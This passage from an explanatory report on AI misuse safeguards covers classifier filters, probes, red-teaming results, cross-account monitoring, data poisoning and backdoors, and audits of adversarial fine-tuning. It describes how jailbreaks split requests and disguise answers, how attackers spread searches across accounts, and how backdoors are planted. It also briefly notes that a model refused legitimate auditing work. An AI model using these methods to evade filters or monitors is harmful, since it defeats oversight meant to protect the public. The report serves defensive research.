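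The prototype also refused many harmless requests, so Anthropic trained a less strict version. In automated tests, a model with this version refused over 95% of new jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. It raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. People usually quote these increases alongside the 3,000 hours of testing, but the testers had attacked the stricter prototype. Anthropic later acknowledged that participants in a bounty programme had found one universal jailbreak for the first-generation system.

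### What separate filters miss

*Constitutional Classifiers++*, the paper on the redesign, describes the two weaknesses. In a split request, the user scatters the parts of a harmful question through a longer, harmless text and has the model put them together. The input filter receives all the parts, but it has to detect the harmful question before the model has assembled it.

In a coded answer, the model replaces the revealing words with others whose meaning depends on the request. This defeats an output filter that sees only the answer, just as a reader can't understand the reply "yes to the second, no to the third" without the questions. A standard encoding is different because anyone who recognises it can decode it without seeing the request.

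An attacker can also combine the two methods. Anthropic had trained the 2025 input filter to block requests that set up a code, but the attacker could try to hide those instructions by splitting them up.

Government testers had found similar problems. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), experts at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) developed universal jailbreaks against early versions. Some of these jailbreaks split harmful text into harmless-looking pieces. One finding led Anthropic to change the architecture instead of retraining the filters on each new attack, though retraining might have blocked those attacks.

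### Reading both sides of the exchange

In the formula for the usual arrangement, Filter(LLM(Filter(P))), the inner filter works only on the request and the outer filter only on the answer. An exchange classifier replaces them with a single score for the pair:

score at token t = f(P, A₁ … A_t)

where P is the request and A₁ … A_t is the answer so far. The classifier first scores the request alone. It then updates the score each time the model has written another batch of tokens, and it stores its earlier work so that it doesn't have to process the request again.

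Having the classifier read the request and the answer together helps against split requests because the model often has to reassemble the parts to answer, and the reassembled text can be easier to recognise. It helps against coded answers because the request contains the key to the code.

For this step, Anthropic ran its existing input filter, a version of the small model Claude Haiku 3.5, on the answer too. This required no special training method. The filter was larger than the output filter it replaced, so the new arrangement needed about 50% more computation than the old pair.

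### Screening cheaply first

The next version reduced the compute needed by using a cascade. A classifier that takes little compute screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a better classifier that takes more. Many false alarms are acceptable at the first stage because a flagged exchange only gets a second check. Anthropic set the first stage's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks in its collection, and about 10% of traffic went on to the second stage.

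The cascade needed 5.4 times less computation than the single exchange classifier. Most of the saving came from a more efficient second-stage model, which alone would have cut computation threefold. Each run of the first stage used about a third as much computation as a run of the second. For every 100 exchanges, screening therefore used as much computation as 33 runs of the second stage, which itself ran only 10 times. Screening made up about 77% of the total, so the obvious way to save more was to find a first stage that needed less computation.

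### How the linear probe works

The cheaper first stage was a linear probe. At each token, the protected model has already computed a long list of activations. The probe multiplies each by a weight, adds the results and converts the sum to a probability:

z_t = W · ψ_t + b

p_t = σ(z_t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z_t))

Here ψ_t is the list of activations at token t, W is the list of weights, and b is a constant. Training finds values for W and b that separate harmful exchanges from harmless ones. Anthropic's probe used the activations from every layer of the model, and versions that used fewer layers missed more attacks.

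A score based on a single token is unreliable. *Latent Undertow* (2026) found that an ordinary typing mistake can shift the activations sharply at the affected token, though the shift fades quickly over the tokens that follow. During training, Anthropic therefore averaged the scores over a sliding window of the last M tokens:

z̄_t = (z_t + z_(t−1) + … + z_(t−M+1)) / M

Suppose M is 4 and the last four scores are −4, −4, 6 and −4 (invented figures). A score of 6 alone would mean a 99.8% probability of harm, but the four scores average −1.5, which means 18%. Steady scores of 2, 3, 2 and 3 average 2.5, which means 92%. In Anthropic's tests, a window of about 16 tokens worked best, and much longer windows did worse. In live use, the system keeps a running average that gives more weight to recent tokens, because this requires storing only one number.

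Training the probe posed another problem. Each example has one label for the whole exchange, but a harmful answer may open with several harmless sentences. If a harmful and a harmless exchange share the same opening, ordinary training pushes the probe towards a probability of 50% throughout it. Anthropic avoided this by weighting the error at each token:

loss = Σ w_t × error_t, with w_t = e^(z̄_t) / Σ e^(z̄)

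A token with an average score of 3 then counts about 1,100 times as much as one with a score of −4. Training barely penalizes the probe for rating the opening of a harmful exchange as harmless, provided it rates the harmful part highly. But it heavily penalizes even one confident false alarm in a harmless exchange. This suits a filter that runs during the answer, because a single alarm stops the rest of the answer.

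The paper estimates that a probe on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, would need about 377,000 operations per token, while a small separate language model would need about 8 billion, or roughly 20,000 times as many.

### Why probes and text classifiers make different errors

Anthropic tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming. With every classifier set to block 0.1% of ordinary conversations, about 1.4% of the attacks got past the probe. The probe did better than the cascade's lightweight first stage and almost as well as its second stage. Combining the probe with the second-stage classifier worked better than either alone, and better than combining the two text classifiers.

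Combining two classifiers helps only if they fail on different messages. The two text classifiers were trained on the same kind of data and both used the words of the exchange, so a disguise that misled one was likely to mislead the other. Their scores on the attacks were more closely correlated with each other than the second-stage classifier's scores were with the probe's. The probe was also trained on similar data, but it used the protected model's activations as input. If the model has decoded a disguised request, its activations may reflect the meaning even though the words don't. Probes also differ from the filters in some proofs of filters' limits, because those filters have no access to a model's internals.

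The test probably overstated the probe's resistance to attack. It used a fixed set of old attacks that nobody was adapting to the probe, and many were presumably written to fool text classifiers. It therefore can't establish Anthropic's claim that a model's internal representations are much harder to manipulate than its output. The probe also flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the text classifiers did.

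Google DeepMind's experience supports combining the two types of classifier but is less encouraging about attackers who adapt. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their cascade allows requests that the probe scores below a lower threshold, blocks those above an upper one, and sends the rest to a language model. With the language model checking about 8% of requests, the cascade made fewer errors than the probe or the language model alone, at about a fiftieth of the language model's cost, although the margins of error were wide.

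The same researchers found that probes trained on short messages did badly on long ones. Averaging over a whole document can dilute a short harmful passage, so one of their designs averages over windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest result. This helped with long messages, but none of their techniques significantly reduced the success rate of attackers who adapted to the probe. Google still put probes of this kind into Gemini, where they reduce the cost of catching ordinary misuse.

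### Red-teaming the four versions

Anthropic paid outside testers to try to get answers to eight forbidden questions from each version. Language models graded the answers against lists of important details taken from an unguarded model's answers. A "high-risk vulnerability" was an attack that got more than five of the eight questions answered with at least half the detail of the unguarded model. A universal attack did this for all eight. The table also shows the computation each version needed, relative to 100 for the original pair of filters.

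| Version | High-risk vulnerabilities | Test queries | Rate per 100,000 | Computation | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters | 13 | 695,000 | 1.87 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.89 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.88 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.51 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The exchange classifier's rate is less than half that of the separate filters, but it rests on two events. At the old rate, testers would have found about four vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries:

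13 / 695,000 × 226,000 ≈ 4.2

If discoveries are independent and 4.2 are expected, testers will find two or fewer about one time in five by chance. Finding two is therefore weak evidence that the exchange classifier was any better.

The later tests add to the evidence. At the old rate, testers would have been expected to find 10.6 vulnerabilities in the cascade, but they found 5. Across the three newer versions together, they found 8 instead of the expected 19 or so. Allowing for the uncertainty in the old rate, a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in twenty. The new design as a whole is therefore fairly likely to be stronger, but these results don't show which of the changes helped.

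The tests also differed in ways the calculation doesn't account for. The separate filters protected Claude Sonnet 3.7, the next two versions protected Claude Opus 4, and the final system protected Claude Sonnet 4.5. Before the last two tests, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions and gave testers sample questions with marking lists, which should have made their work easier. It also raised the top reward to $35,000 and paid less for attacks that worked on fewer questions. This may have discouraged people from reporting partial successes, some of which would have counted as high-risk vulnerabilities. The number of queries also depends partly on the filter, because Anthropic counted only testers who had more than 5% of their queries blocked. A stricter filter would bring more people's queries into the total and lower the rate.

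Discovery times don't clearly show which version is hardest to break. By their own estimates, testers took an average of 27 hours to find each of four universal jailbreaks for the separate filters, and 100 hours to find the only one for the exchange classifier. The 100-hour figure is weak evidence of a large improvement because it is a single person's estimate and could easily be unusual. For the cascade, testers found five high-risk vulnerabilities, none of them universal, after an average of 33 hours. The final system's only vulnerability took 30 hours to find. Anthropic notes that this was the longest time to a first discovery for any version, which means that the exchange classifier's other vulnerability took less than 30 hours.

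No participant in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the cascade. But *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports in a footnote that expert testers outside the programme, whom it doesn't name, found one with substantial effort and automated tools. Experts can have advantages that bounty hunters lack. In their earlier work with Anthropic, for example, the government testers had access to unguarded models, internal documents and the classifiers' scores. A bounty programme that finds nothing therefore shows only that a system resists attackers with the participants' skills, time and access.

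### The final system

The production version, which Anthropic calls Constitutional Classifiers++, combines all these parts. The probe scores every exchange while the model is answering. If the score passes a threshold, a text classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange, and the system combines the two scores:

z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

The probe therefore keeps slightly more than half the weight in the final decision. For example, if the probe scores an exchange at 2 and the classifier scores it at −3 (invented figures), the combined score is −0.25, because the classifier's strong evidence of harmlessness outweighs the probe's weaker evidence of harm.

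Anthropic ran the system on Claude Sonnet 4.5's real traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 in a shadow deployment, in which a filter scores messages without acting on them. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the text classifier, and the system flagged 0.05%, so the text classifier cleared more than 99% of what the probe passed on. The system needed about one-fortieth of the computation of the single exchange classifier, or roughly 1% of the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4. In an estimated 1,736 hours of red-teaming, testers found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak.

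Anthropic describes the flag rate as an 87% drop in refusals of harmless queries from the January 2025 rate of 0.38%. But the version of the old filters that Anthropic rebuilt for the new comparison refused only 0.073%, which makes the drop about a third. The final system refused slightly more traffic than either the exchange classifier or the cascade, and its clearest advantage over them is that it uses less compute.

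The rate was also low because the system screened only for help with a few kinds of weapons, which hardly any users ask about. When Anthropic extended the same approach to most of biology and much of cybersecurity for Fable 5, the filters intervened in up to 5% of sessions.

### How much ability a disguise costs

Anthropic measured how much disguising answers worsens them by testing Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, both plainly and under two attacks that split the request and disguised the answer. The model scored 74.2% without an attack, 32.3% under one attack and 49% under the other. Guessing among the four options would score about 25%, so the model kept about 15% of its above-chance score under the first attack and about half under the second.

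This protects the public to some extent, because an untrained person can't tell which steps in a flawed set of instructions are wrong. But the gap between the two results suggests that attackers could look for disguises that reduce the model's ability less, and neither attack was designed to preserve that ability.

Newer models also lose less of their performance when jailbroken. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* measured the average loss on five science tests, mostly in biology. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its normal score, while Claude Opus 4.6, with the most time to reason, lost 7.7%. Most of the jailbreaks used ciphers, which the more capable models were better at decoding. Under one automated attack, Opus 4.6 lost only 2%.

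The ability that models lose when jailbroken still provides some protection on difficult work. The average loss across all the models was 21.8% on the test that required the most reasoning and 12.0% on the one that mainly required recall. In a preliminary trial on a longer agentic task, several jailbreaks caused an average loss of 40%. Making a weapon may be more like that task than like a multiple-choice test. Still, the researchers advise developers not to count on a meaningful loss of ability when arguing that a model is safe to release.

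### Monitoring across many queries

UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reports that an automated search produced universal jailbreaks against live classifiers from Anthropic and OpenAI. The institute told both companies before publication, and both developed countermeasures. UK AISI says the method took months to develop, and that a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with help.

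The institute doubts that better classifiers alone would be enough, because a search can start again against each new one. It recommends batch-level monitoring, which looks for suspicious patterns across many queries. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, the research paper on the method, explains that a finished attack is hard to recognise in a single message, but the search for it sets off many flags. A company that notices the flags can stop the search before it succeeds.

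Banning accounts that are flagged repeatedly is a simple form of this. The institute used accounts exempt from bans, and it notes that OpenAI would probably have banned an ordinary account after repeated flags. An attacker can respond by spreading the search over many accounts. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that this makes it hard to find related queries in time, and that existing batch-level defences probably detect attacks only after they happen.

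The same difficulty arose in older research on protecting classifiers. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) describes defences that look for a series of similar queries, or for an account that sends many queries on which the classifier is nearly undecided. The first type can mistake a series of similar harmless images, such as stills from a security camera, for an attack. The second may detect an attack late, because an attacker whose queries are that close to the borderline may be about to succeed.

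Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a monitor that links queries from different accounts as they arrive:

1. An ordinary monitor gives each new query a suspicion score from 0 to 1.
2. The system uses an embedding of the query to place it in a cluster with earlier queries on similar subjects, whoever sent them.
3. If the new query is suspicious enough, or its cluster has collected enough suspicious material from other sessions, the system gathers the most suspicious examples.
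4. A language model reads these together and decides whether they belong to one harmful project. If so, the system refuses the new query.

Comparing each query with a limited number of clusters is much faster than comparing it with every earlier query, and the fourth step is rare. About 99% of requests had almost no extra delay.

Brown and colleagues hid cyberattacks divided among many accounts in simulated traffic. An attack counted as caught if the monitor refused any part of it. With ten harmless conversations for each harmful one, the new monitor caught between 81% and 87% of attacks, depending on its settings, and an ordinary monitor with a similar rate of false alarms caught 75%. With a hundred harmless conversations for each harmful one, the new monitor caught 65.8% and the ordinary one 55%. At those settings, both monitors also wrongly refused something in 1.47% of harmless conversations.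 That would be a heavy burden on a service with millions of users, unless the operator used the alarms to decide which accounts to investigate instead of blocking immediately. Real services have a far smaller share of harmful traffic, so the new monitor's advantage there could be smaller still.

Six testers then attacked the monitor for two months with full knowledge of how it worked. They could sometimes scatter an attack over several clusters by changing its vocabulary, so the researchers made the monitor check neighbouring clusters too. The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because testers reused variants of the same attack even when they changed accounts. This is encouraging for defending against automated searches, which also produce many variants, but the researchers did not test the monitor against one.

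This kind of monitoring requires the company to keep its customers' messages for a while. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives this as the reason for the 30-day rule that began with Fable 5. Some attacks use hundreds of slight variations on one prompt, and the company can detect them only by analysing the messages together. Anthropic deletes most of the data after 30 days and logs every time an employee reads any of it.

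Banks, hospitals and other regulated businesses often couldn't accept even that. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced an alternative that lets the messages stay in storage the customer controls. Automated systems search them for signs of misuse or stolen passwords and send any alerts to the customer's staff. This would help a bank discover that an outsider was using its account. The announcement doesn't say whether the systems can connect activity across different customers' storage, which they would need to do to catch a search spread across several companies' accounts.

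## Poisoned training data

Monitoring across many queries works because an attacker usually has to send many messages before one gets through. Someone who can influence a system's training data may prepare most of the attack before sending any. Attackers who poison data in this way often want to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger, such as an unusual phrase, is present. Ordinary tests tend to miss backdoors because the system behaves normally without the trigger, which the testers don't know.

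An attacker can poison either the protected model or the filter. A backdoor in the model could make it answer harmful requests it would otherwise refuse, but a separate output filter might still block the answers. A backdoor in the filter lets harmful content past, so only the model's own refusals or later monitoring could stop it. Poisoning can also make a filter block harmless content, as Nelson and colleagues did to a spam filter in 2008.

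### How many documents it takes to poison a model

Large language models learn mostly from text on the public web, where an attacker can publish or edit pages. Earlier research assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, 0.1% is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each. If attackers needed a fixed share, poisoning would become harder as training sets grew.

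Souly, Rando and colleagues found that 250 documents were enough to poison a model (*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, 2025). The researchers, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 models from scratch. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and their training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. Each set included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, placed at random.

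The poisoned documents taught the models to write gibberish after a trigger phrase and to behave normally otherwise. The researchers measured the effect by perplexity, which is higher when text is harder to predict, and counted a rise of more than 50 after the trigger as a successful attack. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 the rise was over 200 at every model size by the end of training.

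The poisoned share of the training data is

share = N × L / T

where N is the number of poisoned documents, L is their average length and T is the total number of training tokens. Here N × L is 250 × 1,680, or 420,000 tokens. The table applies the formula to the models that had 20 training tokens per parameter.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Poisoned share | One poisoned token in |
|---|---|---|---|
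| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 29,000 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 95,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 333,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 619,000 |

The share falls by a factor of about 22 from the top row to the bottom, but the same 250 documents worked throughout. The required number may still vary, because the researchers tried only three numbers and could have missed a rise in the true minimum from, say, 110 documents to 240. Better evidence for a constant number is that models of different sizes acquired the backdoor at similar stages of training, after seeing similar numbers of poisoned documents but very different amounts of clean text.

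The researchers suggest that a model needs a certain number of successive training updates on poisoned text to learn the behaviour. Larger models also learn from fewer examples, which may offset the extra clean data they are trained on. Clean text probably does little to undo what the model learned, since it rarely contains the trigger.

### What the gibberish test leaves open

Gibberish is an easy behaviour to plant because the model doesn't have to understand a request or carry out a task. Researchers chose it partly because they could measure the result without any further training. It is of limited use to an attacker, who could disrupt a service with it but not obtain harmful help.

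Souly and colleagues tested other behaviours on a smaller scale. They resumed training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the training data. Phrases that looked similar to the trigger rarely set off the backdoor, so a tester who guessed nearly the right phrase would probably still have missed it.

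They also planted a more dangerous backdoor through fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct learned to comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present and to refuse them otherwise. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference. This shows that a fairly small number of examples can plant harmful compliance, but they added the poison during the last stage of training. A backdoor planted through web pages would still have to survive everything the developer did afterwards, including refusal training.

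The study did not test whether backdoors survive the full process of later training. It cites earlier work in which gibberish backdoors survived later training, and other work in which backdoors lasted better in large models, but neither reproduced the whole process at realistic scale. In the language-switching experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poisoned data.

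The results also don't show how many documents it would take to make an AI agent sabotage a particular kind of task, or to poison a much larger model. In a training set of 15 trillion tokens, 250 documents would contribute about one token in 36 million. The trend raises the worry that this might be enough, but the largest model tested had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than today's leading models. Developers that let customers fine-tune models on their own data face a further risk, since a customer may be the attacker.

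### Repairing a filter with new jailbreaks

A filter's training data can be easier to poison than a model's, because it may include text that attackers wrote. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, proposed collecting such text deliberately. They noted that attackers had broken even strong new defences within hours of their release, and suggested that developers concentrate on noticing new jailbreaks and blocking them quickly. Their best method had four steps:

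1. The developer finds a jailbreak that works.
2. A language model summarises its strategy and writes variants that apply it to other harmful requests.
3. The developer retrains the input filter on the original, the variants and a collection of harmless messages.
4. The developer adjusts the filter's threshold so that it blocks about as many harmless messages as before.

The researchers tested this with six kinds of jailbreak on GPT-4o and two small open models, all behind Llama Guard 2. They generated up to 1,000 variants for each kind. After the filter was trained on one example of each kind and the variants, the average attack success rate fell more than 240-fold for the same kinds of attack and more than 15-fold for altered versions. About 12% of attacks across both groups succeeded when the filter was trained on the original examples alone, compared with about 1.3% when it was also trained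 on the full set of variants.

Refusals of harmless messages rose only slightly. That result looks somewhat better than it should, because the harmless messages used for training and testing both came from WildChat, which the filter had probably not been trained on before. Users whose messages differed from those in WildChat might have been blocked more often.

The models in that test are now old, but Anthropic adopted the method. Its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a trial on about 16,000 red-teaming prompts, sorted by date. Training on variants of the earlier half cut the success rate of the later half from 11% to 0.53%. Building the new filter took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one to two hours, although releasing it could take days. The new filter also blocked more harmless content, with false positives on one set of biology questions rising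 from 17.9% to 21.5%. The later prompts came from the same red-teaming exercise as the earlier ones, so many probably used similar techniques, and an entirely new jailbreak would be a harder test.

In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic still listed rapid response among its safeguards. It then knew of no publicly available universal jailbreak for its filters, but fixing the jailbreaks that testers had reported privately had taken longer than it hoped. In June it trained a classifier to block the Amazon technique, which shows that it still repairs filters after a reported bypass. It didn't say in its account whether a model wrote variants for the training data. Between April and September 2026, Anthropic also ran bug bounties on three generations of its biological weapons filters.

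### Why fast repair adds a point of attack

Peng and colleagues warned that an attacker who knew about rapid response might find ways to exploit it. *Rapid Poison* (2026) reports that poisoning a rapid-response pipeline at a rate of 1% made the retrained filter block up to 100% of a targeted kind of harmless content, or miss 96% of harmful requests that contained a hidden trigger.

Rapid response gives outsiders a way to poison a filter after release, because it trains the filter on text from people who are trying to defeat it. It can turn one poisoned submission into hundreds of training examples, just as it can with a genuine jailbreak. The retrained filter then screens every user's messages, so the poisoning can affect people who have never tried a jailbreak.

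Responding quickly leaves little time for checking. A person who spent ten seconds on each of 1,000 variants would need almost three hours, longer than Anthropic took to build and evaluate a new filter. The developer could take more time, but the original jailbreak would keep working while they did. Peng and colleagues noted that rapid response suits cases where each failure does limited harm. If one answer could do serious damage, a repair would come too late even without poisoning.

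*Rapid Poison* goes further and argues that these systems can't adapt quickly, generalise well and resist poisoning all at once. Its experiments show only that one version of the pipeline, which retrains Llama Guard 4, doesn't resist poisoning. Whether an attacker could poison a company's private filter in the same way depends on who may submit jailbreaks and what checks the company makes.

### Vetting submissions

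*Rapid Poison* tested two defences against its own attacks: screening the submissions and using a more resistant model to write the variants. A language model screened each submission before the pipeline used it, wrongly flagging 3.8% of clean submissions and missing 10.3% of poisoned ones. For the hardest kind of attack, it missed 24.1%.

Screening is difficult because every genuine submission is itself an attempt to obtain something harmful, so the screener can't reject text just because it looks malicious. A miss rate of 10.3% also gives little protection against someone who can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 10.3% chance of getting through, an attacker who made ten attempts would have about a two-in-three chance of getting at least one into the training data.

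Cleaning flagged submissions worked badly. It removed the entire submission in 35% of the correctly flagged cases and left traces of the attack in 56%. Discarding flagged submissions would be safer. With a false positive rate of 3.8%, the developer would lose only about one genuine submission in 26.

Developers can also vet the people who submit jailbreaks. According to the February report, participants in Anthropic's biology bounty need approval, sign a confidentiality agreement and work on eight set questions. More than 100 were active in an average month, and the company can train on their attempts. These rules make anonymous submissions harder, but nobody has published a test of whether they prevent poisoning. A patient attacker could behave well enough to gain approval, or take over an approved person's account.

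Jailbreaks from the company's own testers carry less risk of poisoning the training data. Anthropic has built an automated red-teaming system and compared it with its bounties. Training on that system's attacks would reduce the need for outside submissions, but could not replace submissions that revealed something the system had missed.

### Isolating the model that writes variants

The model that writes variants has to read text from strangers, and language models sometimes follow instructions in text they were only supposed to process. *Rapid Poison* therefore tried writing the variants with Meta SecAlign, a 70-billion-parameter model trained to resist such instructions. In a test that targeted harmless legal questions, this cut the filter's false positive rate from 98% to 0%.

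That result is much better than screening achieved, but it covers one kind of target and a fixed set of attacks that nobody had adapted to the new model. Other researchers have since defeated SecAlign with attacks designed for it. *Rapid Poison* suggests that a specialised paraphrasing model might also be harder to manipulate but would probably write worse variants. Worse variants could weaken the repair, since Peng and colleagues found that replacing the weakest variant writer with the strongest cut the success rate of attacks by about 40%.

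The pipeline could, in principle, isolate submissions more strictly. One model could reduce the submission to a short description of its strategy, and another could write variants from that description without seeing the original. A third could check that each variant is a harmful request before the pipeline uses it. These steps would add time and could lose details that make a jailbreak work. They remain proposals, because *Rapid Poison* tested only the screener and the resistant model.

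### Testing the new filter before release

A developer can test each retrained filter on harmful and harmless messages held out of training. Rapid response already includes this test as a quality check, but *Rapid Poison* did not evaluate it as a defence against poisoning. How much poisoning it would catch depends on what the test set contains.

Suppose that a poisoned filter blocks every harmless question on one subject, and that such questions make up one in 1,000 harmless messages (invented figures). A test set of 10,000 harmless messages would contain about ten of them. If the old filter blocked 1% of the set, the new one would block about 1.1%. The developer could easily mistake this increase for an ordinary side effect of retraining, which raised false positives on Anthropic's biology questions by 3.6 percentage points. Breaking the results down by subject would reveal the problem,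 because the filter would block all ten questions. But the developer would have to think of the right categories in advance, and an attacker could target a format or a name instead of a subject.

In a shadow deployment, the developer could compare the new filter's verdicts on real traffic with the old one's and look for groups of messages whose verdicts had changed. This could reveal targeted false positives that nobody thought to test for, although it would delay the repair.

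Backdoors that let harmful requests through are harder to detect with a test set or from ordinary traffic, because neither is likely to contain the trigger. The filter would still catch the harmful test messages and so appear to work well.

### Looking for a backdoor in a finished model

If testing finds nothing, a defender can search the model itself. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models to measure how well such searches work. They started from six models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters and planted four kinds of behaviour. When triggered, a model might stop refusing harmful requests, answer in a negative tone, criticise a particular person, or label harmful prompts as safe, which is the closest of the four to a poisoned filter.

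The defender in these tests has the weights and knows what behaviour to look for, but has neither the training data nor a clean copy of the model. Someone who downloads a guard model from the internet is in this position. A company checking its own filter would normally have both the training data and the previous version.

Some backdoors were much stronger than others. One type made the model label harmful prompts as safe when the trigger was present. Its best version worked 96% to 100% of the time on four of the six base models, but only 15% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B. Most of the models were trained on data in which 10% of the examples were poisoned, a far larger share than those in Souly and colleagues' study.

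The most successful search tried about 24,000 single tokens in each of roughly 150 prompts and ranked them by how often they produced the unwanted behaviour. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases and in the top three in 17. However, the researchers had put the trigger in the list of candidates and inserted each candidate where the trigger had appeared in training. A real defender would not know the trigger or its position.

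A defender could search for a one-token trigger by trying the model's whole vocabulary. But two tokens drawn from a list of 24,000 make 576 million ordered pairs, and testing each in 150 prompts would take more than 86 billion runs. Methods that used the model's gradients to search more efficiently found strings that worked as general jailbreaks, but never the planted trigger.

A model's general weaknesses can also hide a backdoor. On one Qwen3-4B model trained to label prompts as safe or unsafe, 97% of random candidate triggers changed the label, so the real trigger's high rank was not evidence of a backdoor. Hughes and colleagues suggest treating any such model as suspicious. That is a sensible reason not to use it, but it doesn't prove there is a backdoor, because a badly trained model without one could behave the same way.

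To separate planted triggers from ordinary jailbreaks, they calculated a ratio for each candidate:

ρ = σ(prompt with the candidate) / σ(prompt without it)

Here σ measures how much changing the prompt alters the influence of the model's parameters on a behaviour such as refusal. A backdoor tends to bypass the normal refusal mechanism, which lowers σ and therefore the ratio ρ. Keeping only candidates with ρ of 0.80 or less removed most of the false positives and retained nearly all the planted triggers. The paper gives the cut-off as 0.70 elsewhere, so 0.80 may have been chosen after seeing the results.

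Another possible warning sign was a change in scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. Some backdoors shifted these scores by up to 10%, while average scores across four general tests stayed within about 2.5% of a clean model's. But the defender would need a clean version of the model for comparison, and under the benchmark's assumptions, the defender doesn't have one.

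No method found every backdoor, and a trigger need not be a word. In the models that criticised a particular person, the trigger was discussion of that person. Searching for odd tokens would probably miss a filter backdoor triggered by a subject or a style.

Removing a backdoor without finding its trigger is also unreliable. Hughes and colleagues tried pruning, which deletes parts of the network. Deleting half of certain components cut the success rate of backdoors meant to stop the models from refusing from about 21% to between 7% and 10%, but it also lowered the models' scores on a general knowledge test by about a quarter. Backdoors that changed the tone of answers mostly survived. An operator that suspects its own filter has been poisoned can more simply return to an earlier version and retrain it without the suspect submissions. Until the retraining is finished, any jailbreak blocked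 since that version may work again.

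## Fine-tuning data that looks harmless

Some companies let customers fine-tune a model on their own data, usually so that it writes in a house style or does one task well. On OpenAI's service, the customer uploads a file of at least 10 examples, each pairing a request with the desired answer, and starts a training job that takes minutes or hours. The customer then gets an ID for sending requests to the fine-tuned model. OpenAI keeps the model, so it can test it before release and put filters around it.

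The same fine-tuning service can undo refusal training. A policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI describes a 2023 study in which fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on 10 examples, for less than $0.20, made it comply with a wide range of harmful requests. A customer who does this no longer needs a jailbreak to get answers to those requests.

### Why checking single examples isn't enough

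Providers usually check at two points. Microsoft's service screens the training data and then tests the finished model for harmful answers before the customer can deploy it. OpenAI's customer guide *Supervised fine-tuning* describes testing the finished model in 13 categories of harm. If too many answers in any category fail, OpenAI blocks the model.

Screening the data works when individual examples are harmful, but a model can learn something from a dataset that no single example contains. Suppose a customer uploads 1,000 restaurant reviews in which every Italian restaurant gets a low mark. Any one of those restaurants might be bad, so a screener that reads one review at a time will approve them all, but a model trained on the whole set will learn to give Italian restaurants low marks.

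In *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs* (2025), Davies, Winsor and colleagues showed that the same weakness affects filters that judge one exchange at a time after the model is in use. They trained OpenAI models on ordinary-looking exchanges and got the models to answer harmful multiple-choice questions. Neither OpenAI's checks nor a stricter monitor that the researchers added prevented this. A multiple-choice answer carries little information, so the experiment is better evidence of a weakness in principle than of a practical danger. Screeners can also miss harm within a single example. In *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples* (2026), An, Yang and colleagues found that guard models detected harmful material much less often when it was embedded in a harmless example.

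### How an auditing agent works

Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, gave the checking to an AI agent that can examine the dataset and the models together. The agent was Claude Sonnet 4, with instructions but no special training. The researchers didn't use the larger Claude Opus 4 because its safeguards made it refuse to work with some of the material. The agent had six tools:

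- viewing individual training examples
- getting a summary of the whole dataset, which other models compile in sections
- putting the same question to the original model and the altered one
- running a benchmark of 330 harmful requests
- running that benchmark under conditions the agent chooses
- writing and running short programs

The agent typically reads some of the data, forms a theory of what the training teaches, and tries to reproduce the conditions under which the altered model would misbehave. If the altered model gives harmful answers under those conditions and the original doesn't, the training is the likely cause. In one audit, the altered model gave harmful answers to only 0.67% of the benchmark when asked normally, so it would probably have passed an ordinary safety test. Under conditions the agent had worked out from the data, the rate was 31.33%.

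At the end, the agent writes a report of its evidence and gives a risk score from 0 to 10. The provider chooses a threshold and treats any score at or above it as a verdict of "hostile". The main result used a threshold of 9.

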